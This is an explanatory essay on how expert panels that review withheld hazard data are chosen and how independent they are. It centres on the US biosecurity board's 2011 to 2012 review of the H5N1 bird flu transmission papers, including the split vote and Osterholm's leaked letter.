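# Expert panels that review withheld hazard data: selection, independence and conflicts of interest

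## What a confidential reviewer does and what outsiders can check

Governments and companies sometimes withhold evidence about a danger, such as the list of mutations that lets a bird flu virus spread between mammals, or the results of tests on whether an AI model can help a novice make a weapon. The usual compromise is to let a few experts read the evidence and tell the public what they think of it. Readers who doubt the panel can't read the evidence themselves or ask another specialist who has, as they could with an ordinary scientific paper, so they have to judge whether the panel members are trustworthy.

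Withheld hazard data is evidence about a danger that its holders keep from the public because it could aid misuse, is secret, or is commercially sensitive. A confidential reviewer is someone allowed to read such data to report a judgment on it.

Some reasons for withholding hazard data are stronger than others. The case is clearest for gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger properties, such as easier spread between mammals, because nobody can take back a method once it is published. State secrecy often protects the source of a fact as much as the fact itself. Commercial confidentiality protects a firm from its rivals, which matters more to the firm than to people the hazard might hurt. The holder of the data usually decides which reason applies, and can use any of them to withhold an embarrassing result.

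### From appointment to public report

An appointing authority chooses the panel's reviewers and can replace them. This authority may be a minister, an agency, an international organisation or the company under review. Staff ask the candidates about their interests. A reviewer with a conflict of interest may have to step out of a particular decision (recusal) or may receive official permission to take part anyway (a waiver).

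Reviewers next get access to the data on certain terms. They need a security clearance and must sign a confidentiality agreement, and they may have to read the data in a supervised room without taking notes. They question the people who produced the data, argue among themselves and sometimes vote. Someone then writes a public version of the review. The reviewed party may hold a redaction right, which lets it remove material from the review before publication.

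Outsiders see a list of names at the start, a text at the end, and a decision that is separate from the panel's work. In the United States, for instance, the U.S. Code's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2023) gives federal committees only an advisory function and leaves the decision to the responsible official. A careless minister can reject a careful panel's advice, and a government can present its own choice as the experts'.

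### Conflict of interest, bias and a shared outlook

A conflict of interest is a financial, career or personal stake that could sway a reviewer's judgment, whether or not it does. Having one is not wrongdoing, and an outsider can establish it from a shareholding or an employment contract without knowing what the reviewer thinks. Bias is a prior commitment to one answer, which a reviewer can have without any stake in it. For example, a virologist whose laboratory depends on grants for gain-of-function research has a conflict of interest when a panel considers restricting that research. A retired colleague who has campaigned for twenty years to ban it is biased, despite having nothing to gain from a ban.

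Microbiologists on a panel may hold no conflicting grants and have never taken a side, yet still share a professional outlook because they trained in the same few laboratories and learned there which accidents count as likely. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), considered a bias that runs through a whole discipline more significant than a financial one, partly because laypeople have such trouble seeing it. A field may lack people who would have noticed a certain kind of evidence, or its members may habitually overstate their results to outsiders who control funding. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, argues from psychological evidence that experts are open to much the same cognitive biases as novices.

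Money is at least visible. Goldman cites a 1999 study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the analyses with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug company sponsors. The gap does not prove that anyone shaded a result, since companies may choose to sponsor work on the drugs they expect to do well. Still, a reader who knew only the sponsor's name could have made a decent guess at the conclusion. (Whether a stake moves votes on a committee is a separate empirical question, and researchers have studied it for drug panels.)

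Recusal deals with a conflict of interest in one decision but doesn't change reviewers' biases or outlook. To dilute a shared outlook, an appointing authority has to bring in people from other fields, who will know less about the hazard. This trade-off is unavoidable because the people who understand a dangerous experiment best are mostly those who do such experiments.

### Five parts of independence

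A reviewer is independent if they don't depend on the reviewed party for their appointment, money, career prospects, access to evidence or right to publish. People cause a lot of confusion by talking about independence as a single property, since a reviewer can easily be independent in some of these ways but not the others.

In a hypothetical case, a firm has found a way to make a livestock virus grow faster, and the science ministry asks Dr Pohl, a university virologist, whether the method is safe to publish. The ministry chose her and only the ministry can dismiss her. Her university pays her salary and she takes no fee, so the firm controls neither her appointment nor her pay. But the firm employs most of the people who leave her laboratory, and she would like to run its research division one day. The firm's staff also choose which notebooks she reads, and her confidentiality agreement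 lets the firm redact her report.

A press release could truthfully call Dr Pohl unpaid and government-appointed even if the firm had withheld the notebook on a failed containment test. Her report would then be honest but based on incomplete records. Limits on access are worse than limits on publication in that they are harder to detect. Readers can sometimes see that a report has been cut, at least when the text marks the cuts, but even the reviewer sees no sign of a missing notebook.

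### How laypeople can judge experts

Goldman started from a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and has no opinion on the subject that he trusts enough to settle it. The novice has five possible sources of evidence:

- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rival's
- agreement from other experts with one side or the other
- appraisals of the experts by third parties, including formal credentials
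- evidence of the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' past track records

A decade later, in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, Elizabeth Anderson (2011) asked a similar question about citizens in a democracy and was more hopeful. Her criteria are expertise, honesty, epistemic responsibility and consensus. She ranks expertise from laypeople through science graduates and scientists in other fields to active researchers and leaders in the field. Conflicts of interest count against honesty, as do plagiarism, faked data and a habit of misrepresenting opponents. Responsible experts submit to peer review, share their data and answer objections; an expert who simply repeats a claim after a rebuttal fails this criterion. Citizens can judge consensus from surveys of experts, literature reviews and reports from scientific academies, and should suspend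 judgment until a consensus exists.

Anderson tried these criteria on global warming and concluded that anyone with an ordinary education and access to the web could apply them easily. That seems optimistic even for global warming, since it takes some training to find a literature review and judge whether it is good. Withheld hazard data also has no open literature to consult, unlike climate science, which has an enormous one.

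### What survives when the evidence is secret

A checkable signal is a fact about a panel that an outsider can verify without seeing the withheld data. The two sets of criteria yield five such signals when applied to confidential review.

Secrecy does the most damage to arguments. Goldman distinguished two ways an argument can reasonably persuade a novice. The direct way is to accept the premises and see that they support the conclusion, which he thought hard for novices even in open debate. The indirect way is to watch the exchange. If one expert meets every objection and her rival never manages to, she probably knows more. Confidential review removes both. Anderson's test of responsibility also stops working, because a confidential reviewer withholds the data and avoids outside peer review by design, possibly for good reason. A panel can still publish its reasoning. Without naming the mutations,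 it can explain what kinds of evidence it read, why it thinks a competent laboratory could or could not find the mutations unaided, and how it responds to the best objection.

Specialists who have not read the withheld data cannot add much to a panel's verdict by agreeing with it, so outsiders are left with the panel's vote count. A dissent is worth more to them than its share of that count. Goldman's novice could compare two informed experts, but a panel's audience normally hears a single view. A signed dissent restores the comparison because it comes from someone who read the same files, and outsiders can learn from it what the panel disagreed about.

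Outsiders can still check reviewers' credentials when the data are secret, but credentials do little to distinguish one reviewer from another, because an appointing authority will normally pick people who have them. Goldman also treats credentials as a form of agreement among experts, since senior experts certify people who have mastered the methods and accepted the facts they consider basic. Credentials are better seen as a requirement for joining a panel.

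Outsiders can readily check disclosed interests if the disclosure names the company, the kind of tie and the dates. A bare statement that no member has a conflict gives them nothing to look up.

The last signal is *track record*, which Goldman thought might be the novice's best evidence. His example is a solar eclipse predicted for Santa Fe in 2130. In 2000 only a specialist could tell whether the prediction was right, but anyone there on the day will be able to see for themselves. A novice can conclude that an expert whose predictions keep proving correct must have some knowledge of the subject.

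Hazard panels are hard to judge by this test. If a panel advises against publication and the authors comply, nobody learns what publication would have done. Reassuring verdicts are almost as hard to score. Suppose a panel declares ten experiments safe and puts the chance of disaster at one in a thousand for each. If the panel is right, there is a 99% chance that none of the ten ends in disaster. If the true risk is ten times higher, that chance is still 90%. A clean record over ten cases is therefore very weak evidence about which figure is correct, and outsiders do better to check a panel's smaller predictions, such as how soon other laboratories will repeat the work.

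The philosophy paper *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* challenges the idea that laypeople can settle disputes between experts by assessing the experts' reliability. The objection is strongest against using the signals to decide which of two experts is right. They are more useful for the modest purpose of deciding how much to rely on a verdict.

### How much a majority is worth

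The value of vote counts as evidence depends on whether the reviewers make their mistakes independently. Vote counts seem the most reliable of the five signals because they are numbers.

Imagine seventeen reviewers facing a yes-or-no question, each of whom is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least nine are right is

P = Σ C(17, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(17−k), for k from 9 to 17,

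where C(17, k) is the number of ways to choose k reviewers out of seventeen. It comes to about 96%. Now suppose that all seventeen rely on the same staff briefing, which is itself right 70% of the time. They will all be right together or wrong together, and the majority is right 70% of the time. Sixteen of the reviewers have added nothing.

Real panels presumably fall somewhere in between. Suppose each reviewer has an even chance of adopting the briefing's answer, and otherwise judges alone with the usual 70% accuracy. When the briefing is right, each reviewer is right 85% of the time and the majority is almost always right. When the briefing is wrong, each reviewer is right only 35% of the time, and the majority is right in about one case in ten. Since the briefing is right 70% of the time and wrong 30% of the time, the majority's overall accuracy is 73%.

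| Chance that each reviewer adopts the briefing's answer | Correlation between two reviewers' errors | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 96% |
| One in four | 0.06 | 87% |
| One in two | 0.25 | 73% |
| Certain | 1 | 70% |

The benefit of adding reviewers falls steeply at first as the correlation between their judgments rises. A correlation of 0.25, which would be unremarkable among people with the same training reading the same file, removes nearly all the benefit of having seventeen reviewers instead of one.

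Goldman reached the same point through probability theory. The weight of an expert's belief in a hypothesis depends on how likely the expert is to hold that belief if the hypothesis is true, divided by how likely if it is false. For a reviewer who is right 70% of the time, this ratio is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, which should move someone from even odds to 70% confidence. A second reviewer's agreement multiplies the odds by another ratio, calculated with the first reviewer's belief taken as given. If the second reviewer is equally reliable and independent, that ratio is also 2.3, and confidence rises to 84%. If the second always copies the first, the ratio is 1 and confidence stays at 70%. The ratio is still 1 if the second follows the first only 80% of the time, as long as they do so equally often when the first is right and when the first is wrong (0.8/0.8). Goldman calls such a reviewer a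 non-discriminating reflector.

Reviewers can still talk to one another. In Goldman's account, a second expert can listen to the first one's reasons, check for flaws the first never considered, find none, and agree. That agreement counts as evidence because the second expert had a fair chance of catching a mistake. Outsiders can look for signs of this sort of process, such as judgments written before the first meeting or separate teams working from the raw data.

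These figures give some reason to be suspicious of unanimity. Seventeen independent reviewers with 70% accuracy would all agree on about one question in 430. At 95% accuracy, they would all agree on about two in five. If a panel agrees every time, either its members are not independent or the questions are easy for them. A split vote at least suggests that the members were not all repeating one source, as when a US biosecurity board voted 12 to 6 on a bird flu paper in 2012.

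### The US rules on balance and waivers

Several of the best-documented panels are American, and two pieces of federal law shape them. One is the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which covers committees that the president or an agency sets up or uses to get advice. The U.S. Code's *Advisory committee procedures* (2022), published on the government's GovInfo service, makes meetings open to the public by default. An agency head can close a meeting but must give the reasons in writing. The committee must also keep detailed minutes of who was present, what they discussed and what they concluded, so even a panel on secret material can leave a written record.

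The Act has large gaps in this area. The U.S. Code excludes committees made up entirely of federal staff and committees created by the National Academy of Sciences. It exempts Central Intelligence Agency committees and lets the Director of National Intelligence exempt others on security grounds. The Act also does not cover a company that recruits its own reviewers and does not advise the government through them.

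Where the Act applies, it calls for membership that is "fairly balanced" in points of view and in the functions the committee performs. It also calls for safeguards against inappropriate influence by the appointing authority or any special interest. For committees that the executive branch creates, these guidelines hold only "to the extent they are applicable", and the National Academies have pointed out that the Act doesn't define that extent. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* explains that agencies must file a membership balance plan for committees they set up at their own discretion. Courts have mostly been reluctant to rule on whether committees meet these standards.

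One exception came in March 2026, when a judge suspended the appointments of new members to the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which recommends vaccines to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and suspended the new committee's votes. The US Health Secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had dismissed all 17 previous members and named replacements, and the judge found that the new committee was probably not fairly balanced. The committee meets in public, so the case is about appointment, not secrecy. *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee* (Georgetown Center for Children and Families, 2026) reports the judge's finding that, of 15 members, six appeared to have meaningful experience with vaccines, three had tangential experience and at least six had none. Appointments had historically taken about two years, with outreach to professional bodies and a review by a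 steering committee, but Kennedy named his first replacements two days after the dismissals.

The ruling was preliminary, and the remedy may not last. The government appealed the block on 13 appointees but not the suspension of the votes. Raymond (2026) of Reuters reports in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* that, at the October hearing, the chief appeals judge said the order did not explain why blocking the appointees was legally justified. The committee had not met since March, which shows that enforcing balance can leave a country without a panel for a while.

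Conflicts of interest come under a separate statute, *18 U.S.C. § 208 Acts Affecting a Personal Financial Interest*, which generally bars federal employees from official matters that affect their own finances. Outside experts on advisory committees usually serve as "special government employees", so the bar applies to them too. The same official who appoints such a member can waive the bar after reviewing the member's financial disclosure report and certifying in writing that the need for the member's services outweighs the potential for a conflict. The statute deals only with financial interests, so there is no comparable waiver for bias.

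An agency can also avoid a conflict-of-interest review by appointing panel members as "representatives", who speak for a group with a known interest, instead of as special government employees, who go through the review. The GAO, the audit office of Congress, reported in 2004 that some agencies were appointing people as representatives of their field of expertise. Officials at the government's ethics office agreed that this was wrong.

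## The US biosecurity board and the bird flu papers, 2011 to 2012

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) is a federal committee that advises the US government on biological research that someone could misuse. In November 2011 its members unanimously opposed publishing two bird flu papers in full. Four months later they met behind closed doors, heard a classified briefing and recommended publishing both, one of them by 12 votes to 6. One member then complained in a letter to the official responsible for the board that the meeting's organisers had designed it to produce that result. Somebody leaked his letter, and a Senate committee questioned the board's acting chair, so outsiders know far more about this confidential review than about most.

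### The board and its host

The board grew out of the US response to the anthrax letters of October 2001. The government put billions of dollars into research on pathogens, and Congress asked the National Academies what to do about "dual-use" research, which could help bioterrorists as well as doctors. Scientists were anxious to show that they could police their own work before somebody else did, according to *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, a Nature feature republished by Scientific American. In 2004 the Academies' panel listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved close scrutiny and proposed a national advisory board.

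The Secretary of Health and Human Services (HHS) appoints the board's members, and the department announced the first 24 in June 2005 (HHS 2005). The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the department's medical research agency, manages the board and supplies its staff. NIH also paid for both bird flu experiments, which it commissioned soon after an NIH panel called in 2006 for research into how bird flu might come to spread from person to person. If the board found the results too dangerous to publish, the finding would embarrass the agency that ran it. Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute for infectious diseases, was a non-voting member of the board.

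The voting members' names were public. Twenty-two of them signed an article in *Science* in January 2012. *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), from the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, reprints it along with the other official statements on the case. Sixteen of the signers listed a university as their employer. The rest worked for foundations, companies and research contractors, including GE Healthcare and the Battelle National Biodefense Institute. Most of the academics were microbiologists or infectious disease specialists, though Susan Ehrlich, who listed a medical school as her address, was a retired judge.

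The article lists employers but no grants, although NIH is the main funder of American academic biology. A note at the end credits the virologist Robert Webster, who had sat on the 2006 panel that asked for this kind of experiment, with a substantial contribution. Outsiders can look up ties like this one, but it proves nothing about his advice, and the article argues against full publication.

In the hearing *Biological Security* (2012), Paul Keim, the board's acting chair, told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that members were outside the small influenza research community and independent of the funding agencies. The first claim is true of most members, but the second is harder to accept because many depended on NIH for research money and all depended on it for their agenda. They could not take up a subject on their own initiative. "We do whatever the Administration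 asks us to do," Keim said at the hearing.

### Two papers and a first recommendation

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but it had killed nearly 60% of those with confirmed infections. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin each wanted to know whether it could become able to spread through the air between mammals. Both used ferrets, the standard substitute for people in flu research. Fouchier altered wild H5N1, while Kawaoka put a single H5N1 gene into a milder flu virus, and both produced viruses that passed from ferret to ferret. Fouchier described the mutations responsible in a paper for Science, and Kawaoka did so in one for Nature.

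On 12 October 2011 eight board members began to receive the manuscripts by courier, with instructions to destroy them after review. The other voting members and some two dozen non-voting members and advisers soon joined the review. Over five and a half weeks they exchanged hundreds of emails and, as Scientific American reports, spent more than 24 hours on conference calls. On 21 November they recommended that the journals print the conclusions but leave out the methods and data, which only approved scientists and health officials would see. The board had never recommended such a restriction before. In 2005, its first year, it had cleared two papers on reviving the 1918 pandemic virus. Keim later wished the board had had more time to deliberate over those papers, and he had some regrets about the decision because of its effect on policy.

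According to the January article, the members thought the possible harm was of "unusually high magnitude" and exceeded the benefits of full publication. They admitted that they could not easily estimate the risk, because it depended on the intentions and abilities of unidentified people. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the board, disliked redaction at first but changed his mind when the data persuaded him that others could repeat the work too easily.

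According to the January article, the members were unanimous that the journals should greatly limit the details. Keim later told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that the board had rejected full publication unanimously but had settled on redaction by a split vote. The article doesn't mention a split, so readers at the time didn't know that the members, who agreed on the danger, had disagreed about the remedy. That disagreement turned out to matter a good deal in March.

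The health department accepted the advice in December and passed it to the authors and journals, who did not have to follow it. The government promised a system for giving the details to people with a legitimate need, but no one succeeded in building it. In January the authors and other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this research.

### The Geneva meeting of February 2012

The World Health Organization (WHO) called its own meeting in Geneva on 16 and 17 February. The 22 participants read the full and redacted manuscripts under tight security and heard presentations from both authors. WHO published everyone's name and post, in a list that Avian Flu Diary (2012), a blog, reproduced. Sorted by their ties to the dispute, they look like this:

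| Tie to the papers or to influenza research | Participants |
|---|---|
| Led one of the two studies, or headed the institute where Fouchier worked | 3 |
| Ran the NIH institute for infectious diseases | 1 |
| Edited one of the two journals | 2 |
| Worked at a WHO influenza centre or reference laboratory | 7 |
| Worked for a health ministry or national health institute | 6 |
| Other (Keim, an ethicist, the head of a French research evaluation agency) | 3 |

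Thirteen of the 22 participants had a direct stake in the papers or worked in WHO's own influenza network. WHO said openly that it had invited people with direct involvement in the work or knowledge of it. WHO also had its own stake in the outcome, because in 2011, after years of difficult negotiation, its member states had adopted a framework under which countries share flu viruses and receive a share of the benefits. Withholding results from countries where H5N1 circulated could have damaged that agreement, and WHO had warned in December that the research itself might damage it too.

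The group concluded that redaction was unworkable for these two papers. Nobody could set up a secure way to share the missing details fast enough, and because the methods were not new, knowledgeable scientists could work out much of what the journals had removed. The group preferred full publication "from a public health perspective", after a delay to explain the work to the public and review its safety.

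WHO listed that preference among its "consensus points", but CIDRAP News reported in *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) that there was no consensus on full publication. Keim and Fauci did not support it. Keim's position is unsurprising, since he chaired the board that had proposed redaction, but Fauci's shows that funders do not always want their results published. The risk communication consultant Peter Sandman told CIDRAP News that the group would lean against restrictions, both because it included so many scientists and because WHO was concerned about its virus-sharing agreement. He thought that society, not "experts who have a horse in the race", should decide how safe is safe enough.

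The meeting included the right people to review the technical facts. But it was a weak check on the American board's judgment about misuse, because WHO had told participants not to debate the wider concerns and had invited hardly anyone who worked on them.

### The votes of 29 and 30 March

Fouchier and Kawaoka revised their papers after Geneva, and the health department asked the board to review them again. The members met on the NIH campus, watched by about 60 administrators, officials and non-voting members. They had two hours to read in silence. They then heard from the authors, public health officials, journal editors and security experts, questioned Fouchier for about two hours and received the classified briefing. On the second day they voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 in favor of publishing Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications.

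NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) lists the majority's and minority's reasons separately. The majority concluded that the revised papers did not give anyone the means for near-term misuse, because the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly pathogenic and able to spread between ferrets through the air. They thought the data could improve surveillance of wild viruses and influence decisions about vaccine stockpiles. They also thought other countries might see redaction as the United States keeping useful health information to itself, and stop cooperating. They warned that any further details pointing the way to a virus with both properties should stay out of the paper.

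The six dissenters read the same manuscript and found Fouchier's data "immediately and directly enabling". They thought his viruses did spread by air and seemed as pathogenic as the wild strain they came from. They considered Kawaoka's data less of a problem because he had used milder strains, so they voted for his paper and against Fouchier's. They also doubted the promised benefits, because the virus might evolve differently in nature than in the laboratory, and existing surveillance was too slow to catch a dangerous virus before it spread.

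The two sides disagreed about whether Fouchier's virus was still as deadly as wild H5N1. At the April hearing, Fauci said the public had wrongly believed that the virus killed ferrets that caught it through the air. Thomas Inglesby, who directed a biosecurity centre at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center and opposed publication, said it did kill ferrets when researchers put it into the animals' windpipes, just as wild H5N1 does. Both statements can be true because they concern different routes of infection, which helps explain how competent people could disagree. Keim added that the experiments had used few ferrets, so some of the data were less than definitive.

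On 20 April the NIH director, Francis Collins, announced that he and the Secretary agreed with the board. Nature published Kawaoka's paper in early May.

### Osterholm's letter and the NIH reply

Michael Osterholm, one of the six, directed the Center for Infectious Disease Research and Policy at the University of Minnesota. On 12 April he wrote to Amy Patterson, the NIH official through whom the board reported to the government, and copied in the other members and the staff. Science's news site published the letter the next day. Patterson's reply is dated 25 April, five days after the government had made its decision. 660 CityNews' *No attempt to steer biosecurity board's decision on bird flu studies* (2012) recounts that NIH at first refused to show the reply to journalists, then released it on 4 May after sharing it with Congress.

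The fullest summaries of both letters come from CIDRAP News, which discloses that it is published by Osterholm's own centre. Its account of the reply is detailed and includes Patterson's side.

Osterholm's main accusation was that officials had "designed" the agenda and the list of speakers "to produce the outcome that occurred". He added that he was not suggesting a sinister motive, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012). He thought they wanted a way out of an awkward situation more than a careful weighing of risks and benefits. Patterson denied the accusation and wrote that there was no "right answer" that NIH had tried to steer the committee towards. She pointed out that staff had sent members a draft agenda on 21 March and that she could find no comments from him. This is a fair reply to a complaint made three weeks later,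 but the lack of comments from him doesn't show that the draft was balanced.

Osterholm wrote that the speakers who told the board how easily others could repeat the experiments did similar research themselves, and that the board's decision would affect them. He had tried to get a hearing for senior flu researchers who did not do such work, but nobody invited them. *Osterholm's Letter to the National Institute of Health* (Pandemic Information News, 2012) quotes one of these researchers, a virologist who thought that outspoken colleagues were understating the danger. The virologist believed that only a handful of laboratories could repeat the ferret work, but that many could make the viruses once they knew the mutations.

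Patterson replied that NIH had received no suggestions from Osterholm about whom to invite. The two accounts contradict each other, and an email, if one exists, would presumably settle the matter. She also argued that the board needed no disinterested outside expert because its members were experts chosen by the government for their impartiality. This argument is weaker because most members were not flu specialists, which was Keim's whole argument for their independence, so they had reason to want a flu specialist with no stake.

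Keim in effect conceded the point about speakers when he told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that there had been a bias in the witness list. The main speakers were the two authors, who wanted their work in prestigious journals, and a third researcher who collaborated with both groups. He didn't think the bias had done harm, because scientists spend their careers looking for flaws in other people's data and the members had questioned the authors hard. Such questioning works for claims in the manuscripts, but less well for objections that only an absent specialist would have known to raise.

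Osterholm also complained that the board had heard from nobody who did frontline surveillance of H5N1 in animals, even though better surveillance was the main proposed benefit. He said the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Organisation for Animal Health should have been there. Officials at both had told him that the mutation data would change little in most affected countries without major new resources. Patterson answered that an official from the US Department of Agriculture and Keiji Fukuda, WHO's assistant director-general for health security, had covered the subject. Fukuda had presented the Geneva meeting's conclusions to the press in February.

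He criticized the classified briefing most harshly, calling it one of the most "incomplete" and "useless" he had ever attended. He said it did not cover careless scientists who might repeat the work in unsafe laboratories. Patterson could not discuss its contents, but she wrote that many members had told her it was "thorough and helpful", according to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). Fauci told the senators that he trusted the Director of National Intelligence to tell the board what it needed to know.

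According to Keim's testimony, the briefers were confident that publishing the papers would add little risk and that withholding them would do serious political damage. The briefing was classified "secret," but the evidence behind it had a higher classification. "We pretty much had to take this assessment on faith," he said, and he thought it had a great effect on how members voted. Like the public, the confidential reviewers had to rely on a verdict from people they couldn't question properly, about evidence they couldn't see.

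In November the members had chosen redaction. Scientific American reports that by March Collins had told them that export controls and other countries' freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to set up selective sharing quickly, and that trying might endanger the virus-sharing agreement. The members understood that they could now vote only for full publication or none. Osterholm wrote that this "kicked the can down the road". His reason was that Fouchier had just told the board about a further mutation that wasn't in his manuscript.

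Patterson answered that Osterholm was confusing the board's narrow task with a larger policy question that the government was still working on. But the board had recorded its task as deciding whether the information should be made public "and, if so, to what extent", which formally left partial publication open. The practical obstacles were real, as the Geneva group had also concluded. However, the officials who told the members that their preferred option was impossible were from the agency that had funded the work.

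Outside observers, more than Osterholm, also raised concerns about the board members' own interests. Some asked whether scientists who depended on NIH grants could comfortably vote against NIH research. Michael Imperiale, a virologist on the board, admitted the thought had crossed his mind, but said he had followed his conscience in supporting publication of both papers. Fauci called it "preposterous" that his institute would punish members for their votes. Osterholm's own conduct gives Fauci slight support, since he ran one of five influenza centres that NIH supported and still attacked NIH.

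### Did new evidence change their minds?

In a short statement after the vote, NSABB (2012) attributed the board's reversal to additional information that had changed its assessment of the risks and benefits. The members had voted on revised papers, and Patterson insisted that they had not reconsidered the original versions. The members had also seen unpublished data on how the virus was evolving in the wild.

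The vote on Kawaoka's paper supports this. The board had opposed full publication of both papers in November, but all six members who dissented on Fouchier's paper, including Osterholm, backed Kawaoka's. They were willing to vote against the majority on one paper, so they had evidently satisfied themselves about the other. They also gave a scientific reason for treating the two differently, which doesn't depend on who spoke at the meeting.

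The explanation is weaker for Fouchier's paper. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who voted against it, said he had seen no new data that made the virus seem less transmissible or less virulent. He also said he'd had too little time to assess some of the new material, which no one had peer reviewed. Keim reported that even the 12 who voted in favour were uneasy about how dangerous the virus was.

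The board could also have changed its recommendation without new data or a stacked agenda, because redaction was no longer an option in March. A member who preferred redaction, then full publication, then no publication would have voted for redaction in November and full publication in March without changing any opinion about the virus. A member who also preferred redaction but ranked no publication above full publication would have voted against publication in March. Twelve members of the first kind and six of the second would have produced the March result.

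The board could no longer vote for publication with controlled access to some of the data, which probably explains some of the votes. It can't explain all of them, because the majority said that the revised data were less dangerous than the board had thought in the autumn. But Keim and several other members said afterwards that they would still have preferred controlled access, and the board might well have voted for it if it could.

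Too much changed between November and March for anyone to say what led the board to reverse its recommendation. The manuscripts had been revised, redaction was no longer an option, intelligence officials had given their views and WHO's experts had supported publication. On the first day of the March meeting, the government also released a new policy for monitoring dangerous research, which members said also reassured them. Officials could easily have separated some of these influences by asking each member for a written judgment of the revised papers before the briefings began.

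### What outsiders could learn from the split and the leak

The published findings included the vote count and each side's reasons, but not who had voted which way or whether anyone had stepped aside over a conflict of interest. Eighteen members voted, although the board had had 22 voting members in the autumn, and the findings don't explain the difference. Keim declined to reveal his vote. Only the press and the leak identified Osterholm, Relman and Ehrlich as dissenters. They are a public health researcher, a microbiologist and a retired judge, so it is hard to dismiss the minority as security specialists who didn't understand the science.

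The 12 to 6 vote is weaker support for publication than it may appear. Suppose there was a right answer, each member had a 70% chance of finding it, and an outsider began at even odds. If the 18 members judged independently, six of the majority's votes would cancel the six dissents, and each of the other six would multiply the odds by 0.7/0.3. The odds that the majority was right would then be about 160 to 1, which is far too high for a question this unclear.

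The classified briefing is a reason to doubt that the members judged independently. This example assumes that it favoured publication, as Keim says it did, and that it was right 70% of the time, like the members. If each member had a one-in-four chance of simply adopting its answer, the outsider's confidence in the majority drops from over 99% to 84%. If each had an even chance, it drops to 27%, and the vote becomes evidence against publishing. In that case, a correct briefing would be expected to put about 15 of the 18 members on the right side, while a wrong one would be expected to lead about 12 astray, which matches the actual split.

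The 70% figures are invented, and a judgment about risks and benefits may have no single right answer. But outsiders needed to know how heavily the members had relied on the briefing, and they learned about it only from Keim's testimony four weeks after the vote, when the government had already decided.

The reasons each side gave were more useful than the vote count. Anyone who read both lists could see that the dispute depended on how pathogenic Fouchier's virus was, and could put that question to an independent virologist without asking for the mutations. They could also see that the minority doubted the predicted surveillance benefits, which could be tested against open evidence. Inglesby did this at the hearing by pointing out that surveillance systems analysed very few flu sequences in real time and that an infected flock would be culled whatever mutations the virus carried.

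Osterholm's leaked letter included details that the official findings left out, such as who had not been in the room and how poor he had thought the briefing. Readers could not check most of it when it appeared. It was valuable because a senator asked Keim and Fauci to respond to it, and their answers revealed the most damaging facts about the process, that the witness list was biased and that members took the briefing on faith. Without the leak, the record would contain only two vote counts and the written reasons.

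The leak also had drawbacks. Keim said that Osterholm had meant the letter as internal criticism and that publicity made a constructive conversation harder. The leak also revealed that Fouchier had found another mutation, though not which one. A board that let dissenters publish a signed statement, after a check for hazardous details, would get most of the benefit of a leak without relying on the leaker to judge what was safe to reveal.

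### The board after 2012

The board met again in November that year and then did not meet for almost two years, although its charter called for two meetings a year, according to Pandora Report's *Is the NSABB Still Relevant to Today's Biosecurity Challenges?* (2014). On Sunday 13 July 2014, the board's executive director, an NIH employee, emailed 11 of the 23 voting members to tell them their service was over. Keim, Casadevall, Imperiale and Osterholm were among the 11. Begley and Morgan, reporting for Reuters, spoke to two members who had received no warning. "We had no inkling it was going to happen this way," Keim told Science, in a report that Avian Flu Diary (2014) quotes.

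NIH described the change as routine rotation. The 11 were the last of the original members, according to CIDRAP News' *Wholesale roster change coming for US biosecurity board*, and nine years is a long time to serve on a committee. The list also included Imperiale, who had favoured publishing both papers, so it wasn't a purge of dissenters. The timing was still odd, because the board was losing its most experienced people just after government laboratories had accidents with anthrax, bird flu and smallpox. Some biosafety experts told Reuters the following month that NIH had sidelined the board to keep it away from research that NIH funded. Reuters' review of agency documents and interviews with seven current and former members showed that officials had cancelled meetings and narrowed the board's duties. An appointing authority can therefore quiet a panel by not calling meetings, without dismissing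 anyone for a vote.

The board resumed work in October 2014 and has had several assignments since, including a review of federal oversight of pathogen research that it finished in 2023. NSABB's *Meeting Minutes* (2022) show members disclosing conflicts of interest at the start of a meeting. The current charter, posted on the board's official web page, NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*, allows for recusal and excludes recused members from the quorum. It also keeps the arrangement behind the 2012 dispute. An NIH employee calls or approves every meeting and prepares and approves every agenda. The charter budgets a fifth of one person's working time for staff support.

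The board is now mostly inactive. In September 2026 NIH listed five voting members out of a possible 25, one of them from the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. Three would make a quorum. The last meeting listed was on 21 November 2024, and NIH's page shows no published report for the board's most recent assignment, on computer models that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. The Secretary's department filed the board's two-year charter on 7 April 2024. The page shows no renewal, though a federal statute still requires the board to exist.

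## World Health Organization panels on smallpox research and COVID-19 origins

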